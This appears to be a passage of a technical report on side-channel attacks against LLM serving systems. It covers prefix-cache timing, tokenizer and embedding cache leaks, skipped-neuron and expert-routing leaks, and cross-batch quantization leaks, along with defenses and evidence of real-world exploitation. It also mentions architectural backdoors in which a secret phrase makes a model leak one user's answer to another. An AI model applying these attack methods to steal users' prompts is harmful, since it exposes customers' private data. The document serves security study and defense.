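Sun and Xiao found a more basic problem in how serving engines schedule work. An engine processes a limited number of tokens in each step and starts the next step immediately if requests are waiting, so when a cache hit skips 1,024 tokens of work, every request behind it is processed sooner. In one test, all 16 requests queued behind such a hit finished 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. An attacker can therefore ignore the reply to the guess and time their own unrelated requests queued behind it. Each timing is another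 measurement of the same hit, which partly overcomes the limit of one measurement per guess.

This attack counts the engine's steps and achieved an advantage of at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more, on one server at up to half its capacity. Each guess took 20 to 176 requests. But if only one guess in 1,000 is in the cache, the chance that a positive result is correct could be as low as 14%, according to the researchers' error bounds. They did not test a commercial service. A single guess at a 1,024-token text gave an advantage of only 0.02 to 0.11 with four servers and a router that ignored cached prefixes.

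Random delays have the same weakness here as they do against network attacks. *Governing the KV Cache* proposed noise with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, but the step-counting attack kept an advantage above 0.98 under load. On an idle server, reducing the advantage to 0.1 took average delays of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per response, depending on the attack. Sun and Xiao also proved that if customers within normal rate limits can learn nothing from shared text, they cannot benefit from it either, so only the provider can keep the savings.

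### Current defaults

vLLM accepts a salt with each request, but an operator who serves several customers has to supply it. MITRE's *vLLM’s Chunk-Based Prefix Caching Vulnerable to Potential Timing Side-Channel* (2025), the public record of the flaw, rates its severity as low, at 2.6 out of 10.

Large providers mostly keep customers' caches separate by default. OpenAI, Anthropic and Fireworks limit cache reuse to an organization, workspace or account, according to Sun and Xiao, and Microsoft does not share caches between Azure subscriptions. OpenAI turns caching on by default and, for GPT-5.6 and later models, reuses only prefixes of at least 1,024 tokens. On these models, a reusable prefix ends by default at the end of a message, so an attacker would have to guess whole messages instead of one token at a time.

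Someone within an organization can detect cache hits without timing responses, because OpenAI reports how many tokens came from the cache and charges less for them. A company that serves many users through one OpenAI account may therefore let them learn about each other's prompts if it passes this information on or lets them time responses. OpenAI recommends giving each user a separate cache key to prevent this. Resellers that combine many clients under one account create the same risk, and Sun and Xiao report that they and others have found such services operating. The AI provider sees only the reseller's account, so the reseller has to supply a separate key for each client.

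## Running a neural network so that its input does not show

Much of a language model's computation is already constant-time, because multiplying large matrices takes the same steps and uses the same memory addresses whatever numbers the matrices contain. The exceptions are mainly table lookups and shortcuts that skip unnecessary work, and researchers have recovered prompts and answers from several of them.

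| Stage | What can depend on the text |
|---|---|
| Splitting text into tokens | Which table entries the program reads |
| Finding the numbers that represent each token | Which row of a table the program reads |
| Attention and other dense matrix products | Only the number of tokens |
| Skipping neurons whose output is zero | Which weights the program reads |
| Choosing experts | Which parts of the model run |
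| Picking the next token | How many candidates the program considers |
| Converting tokens to text | Which table entries the program reads |
| Ending the answer | How many times the model runs |

### The part that is already constant-time

To multiply a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix by a list of 4,096 numbers, a program reads every weight and does about 16.8 million multiplications, in the same order whether the list represents "cancer" or "pizza". Standard attention reads the stored keys and values of every earlier token, so the memory addresses it reads depend on the length of the text and not on the words. Many models replace negative numbers with zero between matrix products, which a program can do with a mask instead of a branch.

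Picking the next token needs a little more care. A common method keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to, say, 90%. That may take one token when the next word is obvious and hundreds when it is not. A program can avoid this variation by processing the whole vocabulary every time.

A neural network whose arithmetic has the same shape for every input still reveals that shape. According to Kalyanapu, Asher and colleagues in *GATEBLEED*, *Cache Telepathy* (2020) used cache timing to recover the architecture of neural networks. That attack could expose a company's model design but not what its customers write, and the architecture of an open-weight model is already public.

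### Token lookups in the processor's cache

Before the first matrix product, the program looks up each token in an embedding table, which has one row of numbers per token. A row of 4,096 two-byte numbers takes up 8 KB, or 128 cache lines. Entries in an AES table share lines, but an embedding row has lines of its own, so a single cache hit can identify the token.

Adiletta and Sunar (2025), in *Spill The Beans*, used Flush+Reload on the rows of the embedding table to recover tokens and parts of API keys, the passwords that programs use. Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detokenization Leaks* that this attack needs an unusual setting that lets the CPU and GPU share memory. If the whole model fits on the GPU, the embedding table is normally there too, so an attack on the CPU's cache can't reach it.

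Weiss and colleagues instead attacked the conversion of generated tokens into text, which normally happens on the CPU even if the model runs on a GPU. Their attacker is an ordinary program running on the second thread of the victim's core. It uses Flush+Reload on the tokenizer's shared program code to detect when a conversion starts, then Prime+Probe on the core's level 1 cache to see which cache sets the token lookup touches.

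The cache has 64 sets, so with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, about 2,000 tokens share each set. A classifier given one measurement at a time identified fewer than 1% of tokens correctly. But the tokens have to form sensible text, which rules out most combinations. The researchers sorted the measurements into 64 groups and trained a language model to translate sequences of groups into sentences. For answers to general questions, another model rated 57% to 87% of the reconstructions as having the same meaning as the original, depending on the computer, software and victim model.

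Those tests matched recorded cache measurements to existing texts. When the researchers attacked a running AI agent, OpenClaw, they recovered the meaning of 30% of the answers' opening segments, compared with 62% in the equivalent controlled test. The attacker also has to learn the table's layout by sending prompts to the model (250 were enough in one test) and must relearn it if the program restarts.

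Customers of a large cloud normally don't share a core or program code with each other. Weiss and colleagues also tried the last-level cache and found it too large to probe in the short time a conversion takes. Their attack therefore mainly threatens people who run models on their own computers.

### When the operator is the attacker

The most accurate attacks on prompts target confidential computing, which treats the cloud provider as a possible attacker. The processor encrypts a confidential VM's memory and stops the hypervisor from reading it, and the customer can check remotely which code the VM is running. Recent NVIDIA GPUs extend this protection to the GPU. *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta uses this approach to summarize WhatsApp messages without seeing them. Cryptographic methods that never decrypt the data on the server offer stronger guarantees, but *When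 Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) puts their overhead at two to four orders of magnitude.

A cloud provider cannot read a confidential VM's memory but still manages that memory. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues exploited this on Intel's version of the technology, TDX. The provider's hypervisor can temporarily block pages of the VM's memory. When the VM next needs a blocked page, the processor hands control to the hypervisor and identifies the page. The researchers also used cache timing to narrow each access to a 64-byte line.

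The attack targeted the tokenizer, which looks up pieces of the prompt in a table. The table's layout stays the same until the program restarts, and mapping it with known prompts took about six hours. After that, the attack could recover a prompt from a single run. In a test with 500 questions, the recovered text was on average 91.5% similar to the original for Llama 3.2 and 94.2% for Gemma 3, and more than half of the prompts were recovered perfectly. With fictitious customer profiles, the attack recovered complete credit card details 79% of the time for Llama and 94% for Gemma. Moving the model to a GPU would not have helped, because tokenization usually stays on the CPU.

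Intel answered in a security announcement, also titled *TDXRay* (2026), that software inside the VM can prevent such attacks if its developers follow Intel's guidelines. *SNPeek* (2025) points out that makers of confidential VMs generally leave side channels out of their threat model, so developers have to deal with them. Tokenizer developers therefore have to guard against side channels just as developers of cryptographic libraries do, but with far less experience.

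Lee and colleagues follow existing deployments in trusting everything inside the GPU's package, including its memory and level 2 cache. They assume that the operator cannot see which addresses the GPU reads there. This assumption deserves some caution because Gu and colleagues measured signals between MIG slices, though with confidential computing off. Lee and colleagues also exclude denial of service from their threat model, and the length of a request and the time it takes remain visible.

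### Shortcuts that depend on the text

Between attention steps, a model passes each token through thousands of units called neurons. In some models, most neurons output exactly zero for any given token. Multiplying the next weights by zero adds nothing, so some serving software doesn't read the weights for those neurons. This is the same kind of shortcut as skipping the multiply in square-and-multiply when a key bit is 0.

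Jo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SparSEEty*, used it to recover text from a model inside a TDX VM. Each neuron's weights fill 6 to 8 KB, more than a 4 kB page, so the attacker only needs to know which pages the program reads. Fifteen neurons, each active or inactive, can form 32,768 patterns, just enough to give each of 32,000 tokens its own. Real patterns overlap, so the attacker uses a copy of the same model to list the likeliest next tokens and takes the first one that would produce the observed pattern.

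Watching 100 neurons in the first layer was enough to reconstruct prompts and answers almost completely for all five models tested. The reconstructions scored above 0.95 on BLEU, a measure of overlap on which 1 means identical. The attack slowed the model by only 3.7% to 7.2%. It also worked on most models after the researchers fine-tuned them in a way the attacker did not know.

Reading all the weights every time would stop the attack, but the model could take up to twice as long to run. Running the whole model on a GPU would also stop it, but companies often skip weights because they want to run part of the model on a CPU.

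Mixture-of-experts models skip much more computation. In *MoEcho* (2025), Ding and colleagues inferred prompts and answers from which experts a model used. According to Weiss and colleagues, the GPU version of the attack needs access to performance counters and the CPU version needs memory pages shared with the victim, neither of which an ordinary cloud customer would have. An operator could hide which experts the model chooses by running every expert on every token, but a model that normally uses 8 of 256 experts would then do 32 times as much expert computation.

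Large batches hide some of this without extra work. If each token used 8 of 256 experts at random, any given expert would sit idle during a batch of 100 tokens with probability (1 − 8/256)^100, or about 4%. An observer who sees only which experts ran would learn little about any one customer, though the amount of work each expert did would still vary.

Making two program paths take equally long does not always hide which one ran. Kalyanapu and colleagues studied AMX, a matrix unit inside recent Intel server cores that powers down in stages when idle. An AMX instruction takes about 50 cycles if the unit is fully powered and up to 20,000 if it has been idle long enough. An attacker on the same core can run one such instruction after the model and learn how recently the model used the unit. Padding the shorter path with instructions that do nothing equalizes the total time, but the unit powers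 down during the padding, so the attacker can still tell the paths apart.

The researchers tested this on a model that chose between an expert with 24 layers and a smaller one. The attack always identified the expert when their sizes differed by at least eight layers, but did no better than guessing when they differed by two. Models whose experts are all the same size should therefore leak much less this way. The attack also determined with 81% accuracy whether a sentence had been in the training data. The attacker submitted the sentence in that test, so the result concerns the privacy of training data, not of other customers' prompts. The researchers had also built the model so that training sentences tended to go to the smaller expert. Lenovo released a firmware update against the most serious variants in June 2024. The defenses the researchers evaluated raise power use by up to 12%.

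### Reading a table without revealing the entry

Data-oblivious machine learning grew out of work on enclaves, an earlier form of confidential computing that protects a single program. In 2016, Ohrimenko and colleagues designed oblivious versions of several machine-learning algorithms for enclaves. A later system, Privado, removed input-dependent memory accesses from neural networks.

The simplest oblivious lookup is the masked scan of the whole table from constant-time cryptography. Llama 3.2's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens. With 4,096 two-byte numbers per token, the program would read

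128,256 × 4,096 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.05 GB

instead of a single 8 KB row. That sounds prohibitive, but an H100 GPU can read 3.35 TB per second, so it takes about 0.3 milliseconds. A service that generates 50 tokens per second spends 20 milliseconds on each, and the full scan would add about 1.6%. A model with 8 billion two-byte parameters has to read about 16 GB of weights at every step in any case. All the requests in a batch can share one pass through the table, although the masking still takes some arithmetic for each token. On a CPU that reads 200 GB per second, the same scan would take about 5 milliseconds.

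Full scans suit the tokenizer less well. For Llama 3.1, Lee and colleagues counted about 15 lookups per token, many of which depend on an earlier result. Oblivious RAM (ORAM) takes less work, because it hides the pattern of accesses without reading everything. Lee and colleagues chose a version that keeps the table in a secret random order, with some dummy entries. The first time the program needs an entry, it reads the entry from the table and copies it into a small store, which it scans completely at every lookup. If it needs the same entry again, it takes it from the store and reads an unused dummy from the table. An observer sees only reads at random positions, never the same one twice. After a certain number of lookups, the program has to reshuffle the whole table, which is slow.

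Hornetz and colleagues had found that an oblivious table made lookups 53 to 369 times slower, though each still took only microseconds. Lee and colleagues reduced the delay with OTRO. Because a tokenizer's tables never change, OTRO can keep about 26 to 40 copies, each in a different order, and reshuffle one while others answer lookups. It also splits long prompts into chunks so the GPU can process one chunk while the CPU tokenizes the next.

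With OTRO, three of four models produced their first token 2% to 4% sooner than with an ordinary tokenizer on prompts of 100,000 words. The comparison favors OTRO, because the ordinary tokenizer finished the whole prompt before the GPU started. On prompts of 2,000 words, the wait was about twice as long with OTRO, but still only around 260 milliseconds. The fourth model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, processed prompts so fast that the reshuffling could not keep up, and longer prompts took 1.4 to 1.9 times as long as with the ordinary tokenizer. The copies take up 1.2 to 2.4 GB of memory, which is little for a GPU server. An oblivious tokenizer is therefore practical in most cases. However, the step in which OTRO joins characters into tokens is not fully oblivious, and can still reveal the length of a word and how many tokens it contains.

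### Hiding the length of an answer

None of these methods hides the length of a prompt or an answer. Lee and colleagues used 20,000 real prompts to estimate how much length reveals. An attacker who knew the whole collection and saw only a prompt's length in bytes could narrow it down to about 47 candidates on average, and to about two for prompts over 500 bytes. Real attackers do not have a complete list of possible prompts, so these figures are close to a worst case.

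The length of an answer can be just as revealing, as Song and colleagues showed by detecting refusals from a neighboring GPU. A service could pad every answer to the same length. If that length were 4,096 tokens, a 300-token answer would need almost 14 times as many decode steps and, at 50 tokens per second, would occupy its place in the batch for 82 seconds instead of 6. The customer would not have to wait, because the app could show the real answer as it arrived and discard the padding, but the provider would pay for the extra GPU time.

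Rounding each answer's length up to the next power of two takes much less computation. Answers of up to 4,096 tokens would then have only 13 possible lengths. No answer would take more than twice as many steps, and the average increase would be about a third if lengths were spread evenly between one power of two and the next. An attacker could still tell a short refusal from a long essay.

The padding a server needs depends on what an observer can measure. Someone who sees only encrypted network traffic cannot tell real tokens from filler of the same size sent at the same pace, so filler is enough. If the observer can measure activity on the GPU or in host memory, the server has to keep running the model after the answer has ended.

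### Keeping users in one batch apart

Even a program with fixed addresses and fixed timing can leak if it mixes data from different customers. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this on a design in which each expert chooses a limited number of tokens from the whole batch. One customer's tokens can displace another's and so change the other customer's output. On a small two-layer model, an attacker who shared a batch with the victim could recover the entire prompt with about 100 queries per token.

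A more common source of mixing is dynamic quantization, which saves memory and time by rounding a model's intermediate numbers while it runs. In one version, the software finds the smallest and largest numbers in the batch and divides the range between them into 255 steps. If all the numbers lie between −1 and 1, each step is about 0.008. If another customer's text produces a 3, the range doubles and each step grows to about 0.016. The software then rounds the attacker's numbers in the same batch more coarsely, which slightly changes the probabilities the attacker receives.

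Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) recovered 99.6% to 100% of a victim's tokens this way in *Leak Your Data Across the Batch*. Their batches held only the attacker's and the victim's inputs, and the attacker knew the model and saw the probability of the top token. Larger batches and differences between machines would make the attack harder on a real service. The remedy is to calculate a separate range for each token, which many LLM serving systems already do because it is more accurate and can be faster. But Foerster and colleagues found that one of vLLM's quantization modes used a single range for the whole batch by default, as did tools in PyTorch and ONNX Runtime.

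This kind of leak is easier to rule out than a timing leak, because it shows in the model's sequence of calculations. Küchler, Petrov and colleagues built a checker for it at Google DeepMind and described it in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025). They were mainly concerned that someone could tamper with a model so that a secret phrase would make it copy one user's answer to another user.

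The checker gives each user in the batch a number and tracks those numbers through every calculation. It labels each value with only the lowest and highest numbers of the users whose data could have influenced it. A value that depends on user 2 alone has the label (2, 2). Multiplying it by a weight leaves the label unchanged, because weights belong to no user. Adding a value from user 5 changes the label to (2, 5), and two different numbers in a label mean that data from different users has mixed. If every output's label contains only its own user's number, the checker has proved that no user's data affects another's answer.

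Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on 1,680 public model files. It proved 361 of them safe and found leaks in 269, all from an operation that calculates a single quantization range for the whole batch. It reached neither result for the rest, some of which did not meet its requirements, such as fixed input sizes and a rule for every operation in the model. No file took more than 30 minutes, so a company could check each model before using it.

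A proof covers only the input sizes tested, so an operator has to repeat the check for every size in use. The proof also assumes the software around the model handles the KV cache correctly, and it does not cover timing. A model that passes could still reveal a customer's text through expert routing or skipped neurons.

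## Whether such attacks have been used outside research

Nobody has publicly confirmed a case in which a criminal or spy stole a cloud customer's data through shared hardware, whether by timing a cache or by exploiting a flaw such as Spectre. Researchers carried out all the successful attacks described so far, mostly against their own workloads. The lack of confirmed cases could be because attackers have easier methods, because the defenses worked, or because nobody noticed the thefts.

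### The public record

Reports of malware appeared within a month of the disclosure of Spectre and Meltdown. AV-Test, which tests antivirus software, listed almost 140 files related to the flaws. Grooten (2018), in *There is no evidence in-the-wild malware is using Meltdown or Spectre*, noted that AV-Test itself believed at least most of them were proofs of concept, programs that demonstrate a flaw without being used to attack anyone.

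A more capable program appeared three years later on VirusTotal, a website that scans uploaded files with many antivirus programs. Voisin (2021), in *Spectre exploits in the "wild"*, analyzed the Linux version and found that it used the first variant of Spectre to read files its user did not have permission to read. By default it read the file of users' scrambled passwords, which took a couple of minutes on a vulnerable computer in Voisin's lab.

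SecurityWeek traced the program, along with a Windows version, to CANVAS, a commercial toolkit that Immunity sold to people who test systems for weaknesses. The Record's *First Fully Weaponized Spectre Exploit Discovered Online* found no evidence that anyone had used the Linux version in a real attack, and suggested that a tester might have uploaded it. The program was designed to attack the computer it ran on, not to steal from other cloud customers. It probably did this through kernel code that Linux developers had fixed in 2018, and it stopped if the processor had a common protection for kernel memory.

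CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a public list of flaws that attackers have exploited, the *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog*. It had 1,726 entries on September 26, 2026, according to GCVE, a site that compares such lists. The list covers processor makers' products. According to NVD, the US government's database of flaws, it includes a flaw in Intel's technology for managing computers remotely. In November 2026, Google warned its customers about three transient-execution flaws in Turin, AMD's newest server chips. None of the three was on CISA's list at the time, and neither company reported any exploitation, according to The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026).

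A flaw's absence from CISA's list is weak evidence that nobody has used it, because CISA can list a flaw only after somebody has noticed an attack, and it may do so years later. The Intel flaw dates from 2017, but CISA didn't add it until 2022. In August 2025, CISA added an Excel flaw from 2007.

The first variant of Spectre does have a high score in EPSS, a forecasting system that estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw. The score was 93.84% in June 2026, according to CVELogic's *CVE-2017-5753*, but it is a prediction and does not mean that anyone has observed an attack. EPSS scores are also a rough guide. About 4% of the flaws on CISA's list, all of which attackers have exploited, score below 1%.

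### Easier ways to steal data

A thief can steal a company's data without sharing a machine with it. They can steal an employee's password, look for online storage the company has left open by mistake, or exploit an ordinary software bug. CISA's list of such bugs grew by 325 entries between late August 2025 and late September 2026, or about 25 a month. One entry from July 2025 concerns Cisco software that controls access to company networks. An attacker could take full control of the device running it by sending a specially written request. Another entry from that month is a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint that criminals had used in ransomware attacks. By comparison, L1TF Reloaded needed an older Intel chip and took an average of 14 hours to steal one key.

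VUSec, the Amsterdam research group behind L1TF Reloaded, acknowledges the usual objections that such attacks require very advanced techniques, leak data slowly and unreliably, and work only if the attacker and victim share a processor. In *Spectre in the real world*, a talk about the same attack, Raymakers mentions another objection, that reading a computer's password file through a processor flaw is impressive but has little practical effect. The VirusTotal program read a password file this way. Malware on a personal computer can usually read the user's documents anyway, so its author gains little by adding Spectre.

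Cloud vendors and Linux developers have shared these doubts. Hertogh and colleagues also cite Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, and the security company Kaspersky. Others worried more about the patches, which slowed some computers. Grooten wrote in a March 2018 post, quoted by The Record, that for most people "the cure was going to be worse than the disease".

### The main demonstrations

The table compares some of the main demonstrations. In each, the researchers attacked a victim that they had set up themselves.

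| Year | Platform | Attacker's position | Conditions | Time or effort | Data obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Laboratory server | VM on the same core | One other VM, which decrypted constantly | 6 hours | ElGamal key |
| 2014 | Laboratory server | VM on another core | Shared memory pages, idle machine | 2 signatures | RSA key |
| 2015 | Amazon EC2 | VM on the same chip | Large memory pages, older cache design | 64,000 decryptions | RSA key |
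| 2024 | Google Cloud Run | Workload on another core | Outdated cryptographic library, normal cloud noise | 19 seconds | Median of 81% of the secret bits behind the signatures |
| 2025 | Google Cloud VMs | VM on the same machine | Older Intel chip, no other customers | 14 to 15 hours | Web server's TLS key |
| 2025 | Laboratory LLM server | Customer sending requests | Shared prefix cache, one other user | 126 to 212 guesses per token, plus filler requests | Most prompts in full |
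| 2026 | Cloudflare Workers | Program in the same process | Lightly loaded machine at night | About 11 minutes per 1,000 characters | Login token |
| 2026 | Two GPUs in one workstation | Tenant of the other GPU | Model partly in host memory, requests well apart | Length of the answer | Approximate answer length |
| 2026 | Confidential VM | Cloud operator | Known tokenizer, six hours of preparation | One run | Prompts, more than half of them perfectly |

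The figures mostly leave out the work of getting onto the victim's machine and do not include the months researchers may spend developing an attack. Of the four attacks on production clouds, three date from 2024 or later. The LLM, GPU and confidential-VM attacks in the table have not been tested in a comparable way on a commercial service.

### What the missing reports can show

The recent attacks on production clouds weaken some of the objections. The difficulty of placing a VM on the same machine as a particular target, for example, matters much less to an attacker who will steal from anyone. In their disclosure report, Hertogh and colleagues describe an attacker who rents VMs without knowing who the other customers are or where their VMs run. The attacker uses the leak to find out who else is on each machine and what programs they are running, and then chooses what to steal.

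Renting the VMs would not have cost much either. At 10 cents an hour per VM, an attacker would have paid about $1,420 to rent a small VM on each of 1,000 vulnerable machines and run L1TF Reloaded on all of them for 14.2 hours. Account limits might have slowed the attacker down, and many of the machines might have held nothing worth stealing.

Attackers would find expertise harder to buy than computer time. Hertogh and colleagues had to work out by hand how Google's and Amazon's versions of the hypervisor arranged their data. But later attackers can build on published work, including the researchers' exploit code, which Google and Amazon both used to reproduce the attack. The Linux patch stops that version on updated machines, although the techniques could still help someone who finds another suitable flaw. In 2025, for example, a team at ETH Zurich showed that a VM could use the second variant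 of Spectre to steal data normally available only to the server's administrator. *Virtual-machine escape* (Root, 2025) reports that the attack worked on some Intel chips and on AMD chips, including AMD's newest generation.

The researchers told CyberScoop that processor flaws are probably not much of a threat to ordinary users, as the skeptics argue, but that public clouds are different because they sell "remote code execution as a service". On most computers, an attacker has to break in before running any code, whereas a cloud customer pays for the right to run it.

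The lack of reports is less reassuring because providers are not good at detecting such attacks. Ordinary monitoring looks for events such as crashes and forbidden memory accesses, but a side-channel attack can avoid causing any. Hertogh and colleagues knew of no reliable way for a hypervisor to detect their attack, and neither Google nor Amazon noticed it during months of tests. When Voisin wrote about the Linux exploit, three years after the disclosure of Spectre, no antivirus program on VirusTotal had flagged it.

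Suppose attackers have carried out k thefts, and that each had an independent chance d of being detected and reported. The chance that nobody reported any of them is

(1 − d)^k.

Nobody knows the chance that a given theft would be detected. If it is 10%, 50 thefts would produce no reports about 0.5% of the time, so a complete lack of reports would be strong evidence against that many thefts. If it is only 1%, they would produce no reports about 61% of the time, and the lack of reports would be very weak evidence.

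Thieves also have to use what they steal, and the victim may notice. For instance, a company might discover that someone was using its key to impersonate its website. But its logs would not show how the key got out, and investigators might reasonably blame a stolen password. Widespread criminal use of these attacks still seems unlikely, because widely used malware tends to end up in researchers' collections, as the CANVAS exploit did. A few careful thefts by a well-funded group would be much harder to rule out.

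### Did patches prevent the attacks?

Patches may explain part of the record. The largest clouds had protected most of their machines against Spectre and Meltdown by the time the details became public, so attackers had little time to exploit the flaws there. Google had likewise blocked attacks between VMs that used the Turin flaws by the time it warned its customers, but customers still had to protect the programs inside their own VMs from each other. Some could not yet do so because Debian, a widely used version of Linux, had not fixed the new flaw in its stable releases.

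Cryptographic programmers had also removed many of the easiest targets, so the team that attacked Cloud Run used an outdated library.

But some vulnerabilities went unfixed for a long time. Other researchers had described the method behind L1TF Reloaded in 2019, six years before it worked on Google's cloud. AMD first disclosed two of the three Turin flaws in July 2025, for earlier chips, and said that its newest generation was not vulnerable to them. AMD later corrected this, and the Xen Project, which maintains the Xen hypervisor, says a public microcode fix for the newest generation has been available since September 23, 2026. Patches cannot explain why nobody reported an attack during these periods. More likely, few people had the skills, those who did had easier options, or nobody detected the attacks. SecurityWeek similarly wrote in 2021 that many devices probably remained vulnerable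 to Spectre, partly because the patches slowed them down and partly because the risk of an attack seemed low.

### How AI services change the calculation

An AI company's model weights may be worth far more than one website's key, but they are far larger. A model with 70 billion two-byte parameters is 140 GB, which would take more than 4,400 years to copy at L1TF Reloaded's speed of about one byte per second. A 40-character access key would take about 40 seconds once the attacker had found it. An attacker who wants the weights would therefore do better to steal a password or key that gives access to them, as long as the company lets outsiders run code on a machine that holds one.

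Prompts are much smaller and can contain medical details, business plans or passwords. At the same speed, a prompt of 6,000 characters would take 100 minutes to copy. But the attacker would first have to find it, and finding the web server's key took the researchers hours even though the key stayed in one place. The server may have overwritten a prompt by then. The timing attacks on neighboring GPUs are fast enough to monitor a model while it runs, but they reveal little more than the length of its answers.

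Attacks on shared prefix caches are more practical, because an attacker needs only an account and a way to time responses. This answers several of the skeptics' objections, since the attacker doesn't need a VM on the right machine or expert knowledge of processors. The attacks are also cheap, as the audit of commercial services showed. Large providers now mostly keep customers' caches separate, so the best remaining targets are probably resellers and companies that serve many users through one account.

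These attacks should also be easier to detect than attacks on a processor, because recovering even part of a prompt can take thousands of requests. A provider that logs requests could search the logs for long runs of nearly identical prompts, although an attacker could make the pattern less obvious by spreading the requests over many accounts.
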